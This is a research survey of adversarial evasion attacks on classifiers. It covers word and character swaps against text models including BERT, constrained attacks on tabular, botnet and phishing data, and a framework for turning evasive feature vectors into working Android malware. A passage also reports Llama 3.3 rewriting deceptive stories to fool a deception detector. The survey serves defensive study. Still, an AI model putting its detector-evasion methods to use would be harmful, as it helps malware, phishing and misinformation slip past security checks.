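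Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. With a beam size of ten and changes to at most 10% of the characters, HotFlip caused the classifier to give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of stories. In one story, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the predicted topic from world news to science and technology.

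*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest with a larger search space. Each Windows program had 22,761 binary features, which makes about 259 million possible pairs of flips. The winning method used the gradient to choose a group of flips, then measured the true loss and kept the group only if the loss rose.

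They compared this search with a rounded version of the sign method on a detector trained to resist that rounded attack. The detector missed 7.2% of unaltered malware and only 8.0% after the rounded attack. The discrete search raised the figure to 42.4%, and adding random jumps to escape dead ends raised it to 63.6%. The comparison favours the new search, because the detector had never trained against it. The rounded attack still evaded an undefended network 99.9% of the time.

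Two well-known attacks on text classifiers search for word replacements in different ways. TextFooler ranks the words by their influence on the classifier and replaces them greedily. The other attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and recombines the most promising ones. TextFooler had reported the higher success rate, but with looser rules about which replacements were acceptable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared the two searches under the same rules on film reviews. Success depended far more on the rules than on the search method. Under the looser rules, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and the greedy search 91.1%, but the genetic search needed 3,226 queries to the model per text and the greedy search only 77. Under stricter rules, the success rates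 fell to 12.0% for the genetic search and 10.6% for the greedy search.

### Whether altered text keeps its meaning

Those rules are meant to keep an altered text a fair test. If an attack turns a positive review into a negative one, the classifier is right to change its answer. Morris and colleagues list four requirements an attacker might have to meet: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, stays close to the original at the character level, and does not make readers suspicious. Which ones apply depends on the attacker. For instance, people who download a pirated document may not care that someone has visibly altered it.

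Character swaps usually leave a text readable. In HotFlip's test with human readers, median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Word swaps are riskier. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a word-level classifier, they required each replacement to be close to the original word in the embedding and the same part of speech. They found successful attacks for only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had originally got right.

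*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and reported that it preserved meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. To check this, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 that means "agree". In one example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". A grammar checker also found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

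The wording of the question may partly explain the disagreement with earlier studies. Two long reviews that differ in three words are "similar" even if those words reverse the verdict, so Morris and colleagues asked directly about meaning.

They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. Across five datasets, its success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. On film reviews, removing only the rule that each new word be close to the old one raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. Most of the original success therefore depended on replacements that were not close synonyms. Some valid attacks still worked, however. In a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" switched the classifier's answer from negative to positive.

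A large part of the problem is where attacks get their replacement words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Only about 20% were synonyms in the sense the sentence used, and 75% were synonyms of a different sense. These shares are approximate because software assigned the senses. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". Other attacks take candidates from a counter-fitted embedding or from a language model that fills in a blank. Chiang and Lee found that 30 candidates from either source included, on average, less than one synonym in the right sense.

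Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) give a much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust!*, a study of four attacks on BERT, a language model often used for classification. People rated individual word replacements in context, and a replacement counted as valid if its average rating was at least "somewhat agree" that it kept the meaning. For TextFooler, the best of the four, about 24% passed. Since most attacks change several words, the researchers also estimated the chance that every replacement in a text was valid. If each has a 24% chance, two both pass about 6% of the time and three about 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words changed, they concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

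That calculation treats replacements as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together in the same texts, more attacks would be valid than estimated. Hauser and colleagues think the estimate is more likely to be too high, because readers may reject a text with several changes even if each one is acceptable alone.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whole texts instead. They asked 378 people to read reviews altered by nine word-swap attacks and say whether each was positive or negative. Readers gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 71.9% of altered ones, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. For two of the attacks the figure was just 55.4%, close to chance, while for TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly different from the figure for unaltered reviews.

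TextFooler can do badly in one study and well in the other because a review can lose its exact meaning and still be clearly negative. Preserving the label may be enough to test a sentiment classifier, but a scammer or propagandist also needs the text to look natural. The attacks did worse on naturalness. Readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Changing more words made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the original label, so limiting the number of changed words does little to guarantee that the label still applies.

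Small edits can change the correct label more easily in fact-checking than in sentiment classification, since changing "2004" to "2005" can make a true claim false. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to attack misinformation classifiers. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) explains that the contest's automatic score multiplied three factors: whether the classifier changed its answer, a software estimate of similarity in meaning, and the similarity in characters. In a 40-character claim, changing one digit of a date lowers the character score by only 2.5%.

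Human checks sometimes gave very different results. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that judges found the original meaning preserved in only 7% of one team's texts, changed in 63%, and reduced to nonsense in 30%. This was a hard case, because all of the texts came from the fact-checking task and nearly all targeted an adversarially trained classifier. Newer word-swap attacks still have this problem. In *LBA* (2026), the language model GPT-4o rated the fluency of texts from five attacks on film reviews, and the best score was 38%.

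Language models can also rewrite a whole text, which changes many words but may preserve the meaning better. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), annotators judged that such rewrites kept the meaning better than a baseline attack did in all four tasks. This judgement is only relative, and in fact-checking the annotators found the baseline's language more natural.

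*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and the language model Llama 3.3 can rewrite personal stories to fool a classifier that labels them as truthful or deceptive. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's answer after each one. The language model made 90.6% of deceptive stories pass as truthful, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of truthful stories pass as deceptive, compared with 52.2% for people.

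A separate group of 349 people rated how realistically each version followed from a summary of the original story. The language model's rewrites scored as well as the originals. The human rewrites scored lower, and Pfründer and colleagues excluded the 70 lowest-rated ones before comparing success rates. But the summaries were only three sentences long, so a rewrite could change smaller details and still score well.

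## Features bound by rules, as in network traffic and tables

When features depend on one another, an attack must preserve the relationships between them as well as keep each one within its permitted values. Suppose a network monitor records that a computer made 10 connections of 200 bytes each, or 2,000 bytes in total. An attack that adds 5% to all three numbers produces 10.5 connections of 210 bytes each and a total of 2,100 bytes. The change is small, but no real traffic could produce this record, because half a connection is impossible and 10.5 × 210 is 2,205. An attacker could instead make an eleventh connection of 200 bytes, which raises the total to 2,200.

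Researchers call such data tabular because each row describes one case and each column holds one feature. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers that propose attacks on tabular models and sorts the rules that features must follow into three kinds. Some features are fixed, such as a date of birth. Structural rules limit each feature on its own, so an age must be a whole number and a marital status must be one of the listed categories. Other rules link features, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Of the 53 papers, 33 respect fixed features, 38 respect structural rules and 28 respect links between features, but only 13 respect all three.

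Some links are linear, like the debt sum. Others involve multiplication, division or powers. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, use loan records in which the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

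A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month costs 888.49 a month over 12 months, or 470.73 over 24, so an attacker who doubles the term has to change the instalment too. The loan data has 10 such links between features and 19 fixed features. A second dataset, of traffic from a botnet (a network of infected computers under an attacker's control), has 360 links and 324 fixed features. When Simonetto and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the botnet records, a neural network misclassified all the altered records, but none of them were valid.

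### Searching for valid records

One remedy is to penalise violations during the search. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a number that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. For a ≤ b the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. They add the penalties when two rules must both hold, and use the smaller one when either rule is enough. In the connections example, the rule that the total equals connections times bytes gives a penalty of |2,100 − 2,205| = 105.

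Their constrained version of PGD, called C-PGD, then maximises

loss − sum of penalties

This discourages violations but does not forbid them, so the search can break a rule if the loss rises by more than the penalty. C-PGD also leaves the more awkwardly shaped penalties out of its gradient and tries to repair those violations after each step. It found valid adversarial examples for 9.85% of loan records and for none of the botnet records.

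Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, let the weight on each penalty change during the search. If a record violates a rule by an amount v, their method adds

λv + ½ρv²

to the quantity it minimises, and it raises λ while the violation persists. The method looks for a single perturbation that works on many records at once. On lending, network, medical and industrial data, its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier method, counting only records that satisfied the rules.

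Another option is to run an ordinary attack and repair the result. Simonetto and colleagues passed PGD's output to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules. The solver produced a valid record for every botnet example, but none of the repaired records still fooled the model. Repair can easily undo an attack. For example, if an attack raises only the average size of a connection, recomputing that average from the total and the count restores the original record.

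*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) changes linked features together so that they stay consistent. In each round, it picks the feature with the largest gradient among those the attacker can change. If that feature is independent, FENCE changes it alone and keeps the record within a set distance of the original. If it belongs to a family of linked features, FENCE changes one representative of the family and recomputes the others from it. If the new record is then too far from the original, FENCE halves the change to the representative and tries again. The attack ends when the classifier mislabels the record or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

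Suppose the attacker adds two connections of 500 bytes each to the original 10. The count rises to 12, the total to 3,000 bytes, the average to 250 and the maximum to 500, while the minimum stays at 200. A family update makes all these changes at once, so the search never produces a record that breaks the rules.

On botnet traffic, FENCE succeeded 99% of the time within an L2 distance of 16. At distances above 10, successful attacks needed at most 12 extra connections. Chernikova and Oprea also tested FENCE against a classifier of malicious web domains, using 412 domains that the classifier had caught. FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of them, though training the classifier on FENCE's examples later cut this to 16.5%. A standard image attack succeeded on 98%, but its records were invalid. In one record, a single computer made 233.56 connections to a domain, which is not a whole number, and the average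 per computer was 59.94 when it should have equalled the total. When Chernikova and Oprea repaired the image attack's records afterwards, only 2 of the 412 attacks succeeded.

Choosing features at random, with the rest of FENCE unchanged, still gave a 91.7% success rate on the domains. Randomising the size of the changes as well cut the rate to 57%. FENCE handles more types of rule than most feature-space attacks, according to *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), but someone has to define the families and their update rules for each new application.

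Genetic search needs only the rules themselves. MoEvA2, the second attack from Simonetto and colleagues, starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid because it describes something real. As in the genetic attack on text, the search changes and recombines these copies over many rounds. It keeps the records with the best trade-off between the model's output, the distance from the original and the total penalty.

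The table gives results against neural networks, as percentages of the original records.

| Data | Attack | Fooled the model | Satisfied the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loans | PGD | 22.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Loans | C-PGD | 22.0 | 61.7 | 9.9 |
| Loans | Genetic search | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Botnet | PGD | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
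| Botnet | C-PGD | 17.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | Genetic search | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Genetic search does not use gradients, so it can also attack random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Its success rate was only 41.5% on loans and 5.4% on botnet traffic. Random forests may be harder to fool with valid records, but a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

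### Learning the rules from data

All these attacks need a list of rules. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 14 papers relied on experts to write down the links between features, and five extracted them from data. Others trained a generative model on real records, hoping its output would follow the same rules. The review cites a test in which up to 99% of such output broke known rules.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from database research to learn denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never occur together. For example, a web address cannot be 20 characters long and contain 25 digits. The method finds these rules by comparing pairs of training records. It allows a violation rate of up to 1% so that a few malformed records do not cause it to reject a useful rule.

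A set of learned rules can include false rules, which reject genuine records, or lack true ones, which lets impossible records through. To measure both errors, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested learned rules on genuine records from a bank's marketing data and on records they had altered to break rules that people had already identified. For example, a client the bank never contacted in an earlier campaign cannot have a result from that campaign. The 5,000 learned rules they chose accepted 88.3% of the genuine records and rejected 75.1% of the altered ones. An older learning method produced 51,000 rules, which accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but rejected only 7.9% of the altered ones.

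An attack can look far more successful than it is if the rules used to judge it are incomplete. On the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured a success rate of about 78% for CaFA when they used a weak set of learned rules. With a much better set, the rate fell to about 30%. Some of this drop may come from false rules, since the better set also rejected more genuine records.

A model can look safer than it is if the attack used to test it handles the rules badly. Earlier work by Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that such rules make models much harder to attack, because its best attack on a phishing detector succeeded only 60% of the time. CaFA reached 87.6% under the same kind of rules.

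CaFA first searches for a record that fools the model, using a version of PGD that scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features and switches categories outright. By default, no numerical feature may move by more than a thirtieth of its range. A solver then changes as few additional features as it can to make the record satisfy the learned rules.

CaFA can also reduce the number of features an attacker has to change by repeating the search and freezing the least useful feature each time. On the phishing data, this cut the average from 5.5 to 3.1 out of 10, but the success rate fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. The number of changed features is a rough measure of cost, because changing a web address may mean buying a new domain, while changing a link on a page costs almost nothing.

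The next table shows how often each attack fooled an ordinary neural network with a record that satisfied the learned rules. For the income data, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than a set amount.

| Attack | Phishing (%) | Bank (%) | Income (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| C-PGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| Genetic search | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
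| CaFA | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| CaFA, changing fewer features | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

PGD fooled the phishing detector every time, but only 0.3% of its records were valid. Genetic search, which had been nearly perfect on the loan and botnet data, did much worse here, so its earlier results do not show that it can find nearly every valid adversarial example.

### Scoring attacks that break the rules

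Invalid records still distort robustness tests. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a network intrusion detector that used two numerical and two categorical features. One categorical feature was the state of the connection, and each possible state had its own column, with a 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. HopSkipJumpAttack, an image attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, put values as high as 247,739 in these columns.

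The attack changed the model's answer on 81.8% of records. A version that rounded its output to valid types and categories did so on 42.9%. Silva and colleagues also introduced a score that lowers an attack's success rate if its records are invalid or far from the originals. The first attack's records were so far from the originals that the formula multiplied its rate by about 0.0014, giving a score of 0.12%. The second attack's score stayed at 42.9%. The 0.12% therefore doesn't measure the share of altered records that were valid.

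Testing a detector with poorly chosen attacks can make it look more robust than it is, even when invalid records are discounted. On an overall robustness scale from 0 to 100, the detector scored 73 against the strongest unconstrained attack and only 13 against the strongest attack suited to tabular data. A2PM, one of the attacks suited to tabular data, changed the model's answer on 89.2% of records, more than the unconstrained image attack had. The tests checked only data types and categories, not links between features, so they may have counted some impossible records as valid.

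### Different budgets for different features

Adversarial training can take some account of these dependencies without a full list of rules. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit ‖d‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωd‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that makes some changes use up more of the budget than others. In the simplest case, Ω has one weight for each feature. If ε is 1 and two features have weights of 1 and 10, the first can change by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.1. The weights can reflect how strongly each feature is related to the label, and the trainer can rule out changes to fixed features altogether.

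Ω can also reflect how features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Raising both by 1 gives an L2 distance of 1.41, and so does raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account, is 1.03 for the first change and 4.47 for the second. A budget of 2 on Mahalanobis distance would allow only the first change.

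Using correlations between features is a compromise between treating every feature alike and enforcing exact rules. It penalizes unlikely combinations more heavily, but it cannot guarantee that a loan instalment is correct or that a count of connections is a whole number.

Erdemir and colleagues compared networks trained with equal and unequal budgets, matching the average size of the perturbations. The unequal budgets reported here used the correlations among harmless or legitimate examples. An ordinary network detected 11.1% of malicious PDF files that a separate attack had altered, compared with 87.4% for equal budgets and 92.9% for unequal ones. Accuracy on unaltered files was 97.6% with equal budgets and 97.8% with unequal ones. Unequal budgets also did better on altered Windows malware at every budget tested.

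The improvement was often larger on Twitter spam. At an average training perturbation of 1, the network trained with equal budgets detected 33.0% to 53.2% of altered spam accounts, while the one trained with unequal budgets detected 61.9% to 88.8%, depending on the attack. On 155 altered credit applications, unequal budgets again did better at every perturbation size tested. The credit and spam tests are less realistic than the malware tests, because Erdemir and colleagues treated whole-number features as continuous and did not check that the altered records were possible.

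### Valid records that no real object matches

If an expert has written the rules correctly, every real object satisfies them. But a record can satisfy every known rule and still break one that nobody has written down. A record may also be possible but impractical for the attacker to produce. In one of FENCE's successful records, a domain's registration age rose from 349 to 3,616. If those figures are days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years.

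The rules also don't ensure that the original label still applies. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant's status from employed to unemployed. The new record may be valid, but the bank may now have good reason to refuse the loan. Only six of the 53 papers they reviewed checked whether the label still applied. Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, reject this requirement for tabular data, arguing that an attack matters whenever the attacker achieves their goal with a possible record, even if the correct label has changed. This view makes sense for a fraudster who only wants the money, but it means that some attacks succeed without the model making an error.

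Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether valid records correspond to real objects. They took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each one by hand so that its features matched the record an attack had produced. With CaFA's records, they could build pages that evaded their own detector in at most six of the 11 cases. Enforcing the learned rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible. The rules covered obvious facts, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but did not capture subtler links between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink on a page.

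## From a feature vector back to a working program

Ben-Tov and colleagues had a target feature vector for each of their 11 phishing pages, but they could edit at most six of the pages to evade their detector. Researchers call the task of finding a real object that matches a chosen vector the inverse feature-mapping problem. It has no general solution for programs and documents because the feature mapping φ, which turns an object z into a vector x, cannot be inverted.

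Recovering a program from a feature vector is hard partly because many programs can share the same vector. Drebin's vector records which strings an app contains, but not how often they occur or what the code does with them. The detector cannot distinguish two apps with the same 48 strings, even if one sends premium text messages and the other contains the code for sending them but never runs it. An attacker who finds a vector that evades Drebin still has to find a program that has this vector and does what the attacker wants.

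The other obstacle is that many vectors correspond to no object. Suppose one feature is 1 if an app calls the system function for sending text messages, and another is 1 if the app calls any system function. The pair (1, 0) is impossible, but an attack that edits the vector directly could easily produce it by flipping only the second feature of (1, 1). *Tarallo* (2025), which deals with detectors that read a program's sequence of calls to system functions, describes the mapping from programs to feature vectors as generally not surjective, meaning that some points in feature space correspond to no program.

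Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) faced both obstacles in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, where they attacked classifiers that identify a program's author from coding style. These classifiers count words in the source code and pairs of neighbouring elements in its syntax tree, a diagram of the code's grammatical structure. An attack that raises and lowers these counts directly can produce a vector that no program could have, because it includes a pair that the programming language forbids.

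*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) notes that an adversarial example exists only in theory if the attacker cannot solve the inverse problem. Much early work produced only such theoretical examples. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) lists 11 studies of attacks on PDF malware detectors and marks four as changing only feature values.

### Three kinds of feature mapping

The inverse problem barely arises if the mapping is invertible. Suppose a model divides an image's pixel values z by 255 to get its features x. An attacker who has found an adversarial x can multiply it by 255 and round to whole numbers to get an image.

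A mapping that nobody can invert may still be differentiable, which means that its output changes smoothly with its input. Suppose a mapping replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, and so do pixels of 0.4 and 0.6, so the average does not determine the pixels. But raising either pixel by 0.1 always raises the average by 0.05, and the attacker can use this to carry the gradient back to the pixels:

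gradient for the object = (derivative of φ) × (gradient for the features)

If the loss rises at a rate of 3 with the average of two pixels, it rises at a rate of 1.5 with each pixel. The attacker can therefore search over the pixels directly, without having to find pixels that produce a given average.

Pierazzi and colleagues put image and audio classifiers in this group because they treat the numbers inside the network as the features. They also include text classifiers that convert words to embeddings. The gradient is less useful for text, since it can only be used to choose swaps, as in HotFlip.

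Most malware detectors use mappings that are neither invertible nor differentiable. Changing one letter of a web address in an app removes the original string, so its coordinate in Drebin's vector jumps from 1 to 0. Changing a picture in the app usually leaves the vector unchanged. The vector is constant between jumps, so there is no useful gradient to follow. *REPLICANT* (2026) also describes the mappings for real programs as non-invertible and non-differentiable, and adds that they are often lossy, meaning they discard information about the program.

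An attacker can still build an approximate inverse, for instance by looking up a piece of code that contains each wanted string. *PAD* (2023) points out that the round trip then fails. If ψ is the approximate inverse and x′ is the wanted vector,

φ(ψ(x′)) ≠ x′

so the detector reads a different vector from the one the attacker planned.

It can also be hard to work out how a change in the program will affect the vector. Quiring and colleagues found that moving one variable's declaration to another line changes a series of word and syntax features. Some mappings also rescale the counts. For example, if each feature is a word's share of the program, adding a fourth "int" to a program of 100 words raises the share of "int" from 3% to about 4% and slightly lowers the share of every other word.

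### Four constraints on the real object

Pierazzi and colleagues start from the object instead of the vector. A transformation T turns an object z into another object, T(z), and an attacker can apply several in sequence. The result is a valid attack only if it meets four constraints.

The first is that the attacker can use only available transformations. For a digital image, these could be all changes that set pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255. For a program, they might be inserting code from other programs, or a fixed list of rewrites such as replacing one kind of loop with another. Which transformations are available depends on the attacker's methods as well as the type of file. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) treated removing content from malicious PDF files as infeasible. Xu and colleagues later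 did remove content in their attack, and ran each altered file to check that it still worked.

The second constraint is preserved semantics: the object must keep its meaning or function. An altered picture of a cat should still show a cat, and altered malware should still do its harmful work. Formally, the framework requires z and T(z) to give the same result on every test in an automated suite. For images, researchers usually replace the tests with a limit on the size of the change.

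No set of tests can prove that an altered program is equivalent to the original. Quiring and colleagues define two programs as equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Researchers therefore either use only changes designed to preserve behaviour or run the altered program and compare its behaviour with the original's. The first method works only if the design is correct, and the second can miss behaviour that the test run does not trigger.

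Plausibility, the third constraint, concerns how the object looks to a person. One attack on face recognition used printed spectacle frames with smooth colour transitions to pass for ordinary glasses. For source code, Quiring and colleagues required readable code that a developer might have written, with no junk statements or odd syntax. The 15 participants in their study had difficulty telling the altered code from unmodified code. Whether an attacker needs plausibility depends on the goal, as with Morris and colleagues' example of pirated documents. It matters much more to someone who wants to frame another programmer than to someone whose code nobody will read.

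Finally, the attack must have robustness to preprocessing, so that routine processing before classification does not undo it. Compressing an image can remove faint pixel noise, and a program-analysis tool can delete code that never runs. If A is a processing step, the formal requirement is

A(T(z)) = T(z)

This requirement is stricter than an attacker needs. Compression slightly alters almost any photograph, so few images would meet the requirement exactly, but an attack still works if the classifier misclassifies the compressed image.

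The constraint also helps separate deep weaknesses from superficial ones. Quiring and colleagues did not let their attack alter spaces or tabs, because any code formatter can standardise them. After attacking PDF detectors, Xu and colleagues found that the presence of font objects had strongly influenced the classification, although it has little to do with whether a file is malicious. A defender can easily discard such features, so an attack that depends on them may not work for long. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) lists "absent artifacts" among the four constraints in place of robustness to preprocessing.

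Pierazzi and colleagues used the framework to compare attacks from different fields. The table covers six of them. Its last column refers to features that change only because the altered object had to stay valid.

| Target | Available changes | How the attack preserves meaning | Side-effect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Any pixel values | Limit on the size of the change | None |
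| Speech recogniser | Added sound | Limit on loudness | None |
| Text classifier | Swapped characters or words | Lookalike characters, similar words | None |
| Source-code authorship | Fixed list of rewrites | Rewrites designed to preserve behaviour | Almost none |
| PDF malware detector | Adding or removing elements | Running the file to check it | Almost none |
| Android malware detector | Adding harmless code | Added code never runs | Yes |

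The same constraints apply to network traffic, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) uses them to describe attacks on intrusion detectors. An attacker can often change only outgoing packets, and only as they are sent, so there are far fewer available transformations than traffic records that obey every rule.

### Features that change as a side effect

An attacker who wants a particular string in an app's vector may have to add a call to a system function. The call needs valid parameters, the code that supplies them may need further components, and each addition can put more strings into the vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If d is the change the attacker wanted and h is the vector of side effects, the detector reads x + d + h. The attack then becomes

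choose T to minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + d + h), subject to the four constraints

where f is lower the more strongly the detector favours the attacker's wanted label. For malware, f can be the malware score.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a linear detector with three features, weighted (−0.5, 1, 1). The attacker's app has the vector (0, 1, 0), so its malware score is 1. The attacker can make one change, either adding feature 1 or removing feature 2.

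Adding feature 1 works better than removing feature 2, although the weights alone suggest the opposite. Adding feature 1 has no side effects and lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Removing feature 2 would lower the score by 1 on its own, but the only way to remove it in the real app also adds feature 3. In that case d is (0, −1, 0) and h is (0, 0, 1), so the detector's input is (0, 0, 1) and the score is still 1.

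To take this into account, the attacker can give each change its own column in a matrix E, with 1 for a feature the change adds, −1 for one it removes and 0 for the rest:

E = [ 1 0 ; 0 −1 ; 0 1 ]

Each row of E stands for one of the three features. Multiplying the weights by E gives the true effect of each change: −0.5 for the first change and −1 + 1 = 0 for the second. When several changes add the same feature, the sum counts it more than once, so a further step reduces the total to 1.

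Side effects can also help an attacker. If feature 3 had a weight of −1 instead, removing feature 2 would lower the score by 2, twice what the attacker planned. Pierazzi and colleagues note that side effects don't follow any particular direction of the gradient, and that the same insertion can have different side effects in different programs.

They compare side effects to the projection step in PGD. In both cases, the search produces a point that violates the constraints, and the attacker has to move to one that satisfies them. A simple formula gives the new point for a norm ball, but no formula describes the set of working programs, which may consist of separate regions with nothing valid between them. The attacker may not know the altered program's feature vector until they have built the program.

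This uncertainty makes it risky to stop as soon as the planned vector crosses the threshold. Suppose a detector flags scores above 0. If the planned vector scores −0.1 and side effects add 0.3, the real program scores 0.2 and the detector catches it. With the same side effects, a planned vector that scores −1 becomes a program that scores −0.7, which still evades detection. Biggio and colleagues also argue for going further because a defender could move the threshold slightly and stop attacks that barely cross it. If the planned vector has the lowest score that the feature-space constraints permit, side effects can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

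Researchers disagree about how well an attacker can predict side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that this is generally infeasible for software. Scano and colleagues reply that for Drebin, an attacker can use simple string matching to work out which features each small change adds or hides. On 100 malicious apps, their attack always evaded the detector and changed as few features as an attack computed on the vectors alone, an average of 1.0 against standard Drebin and 6.2 against a hardened version. But Scano and colleagues agree that it is not feasible to estimate beforehand the side effects of importing whole blocks of code with their dependencies. The size of the problem therefore depends on the kind of change and the detector. In preliminary experiments with a refined set of Drebin features, *PAD* found that side effects did not notably weaken attacks.

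The definition also leaves out some unplanned changes. Quiring and colleagues found that moving a variable's declaration alters several features, yet Pierazzi and colleagues list Quiring's attack as having almost no side effects. This is probably because those features change as a direct result of the rewrite, not because of extra work needed to keep the program valid. Both kinds of change make it harder for an attacker to reach a chosen vector.

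### When a real attack exists

Two theorems by Pierazzi and colleagues connect attacks on vectors with attacks on real objects. Under the first, an attacker can turn z into a valid object that fools the model only if some vector x + d also fools the model and satisfies the feature-space constraints, which are the limits the four constraints impose on the vector.

To prove this, suppose a real attack exists. Subtracting x from the altered object's vector gives a change d. The object is valid, so d satisfies the feature-space constraints, and it fools the model, so x + d does too. Every real attack therefore gives a feature-space attack, so if no feature-space attack exists, no real attack does either.

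The three-feature detector shows how a defender could use this. Suppose the detector flags scores above 0.4 and the attacker can only add features. The lowest score the attacker can reach is 0.5, by adding feature 1, so no permitted vector evades the detector. The defender can conclude, without building any apps, that no app made by adding features will evade it either.

The converse fails, because a feature-space attack can exist even when no real app evades the detector. Suppose the attacker can add feature 1, remove feature 2, or do both. In feature space, doing both gives the vector (1, 0, 0), which scores −0.5 and evades the detector. In the real app, removing feature 2 brings in feature 3, so the vector is (1, 0, 1) and the score is 0.5. The original app scores 1, adding only feature 1 gives 0.5, and removing only feature 2 gives 1, so the detector catches all four apps.

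*Phantomware* (2026) makes the same point about malware in general. A given program may have no evasive version, in which case no search method can find one. The number of evasive versions an attack finds can also vary widely between programs.

The first theorem explains why success rates measured on vectors tend to overstate what attackers can do, as *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes. But this holds only if the feature-space search is good and its constraints are correct. A weak search can miss attacks that exist, as the early tests of the PAD-SMA detector did. A defender who assumes that attackers can only add features also learns nothing about attackers who can delete them. Within these limits, attacks on vectors remain a useful worst-case test. At a 2025 competition in robust Android malware detection, *DeepTrust* (2025) won first place, outperforming the next-best entry by up to 266%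 under feature-space attacks.

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. If a feature-space attack exists, and the attacker can produce every permitted change d exactly, then a real attack exists too. In symbols, for every d that satisfies the feature-space constraints there must be a valid T with

φ(T(z)) = x + d

so that the side-effect vector is zero. The attacker finds a d that fools the model and applies the matching T. The proof builds T one feature at a time. If the attacker knows a valid transformation that sets any single feature to any value and leaves the others alone, a sequence of these reaches any target vector.

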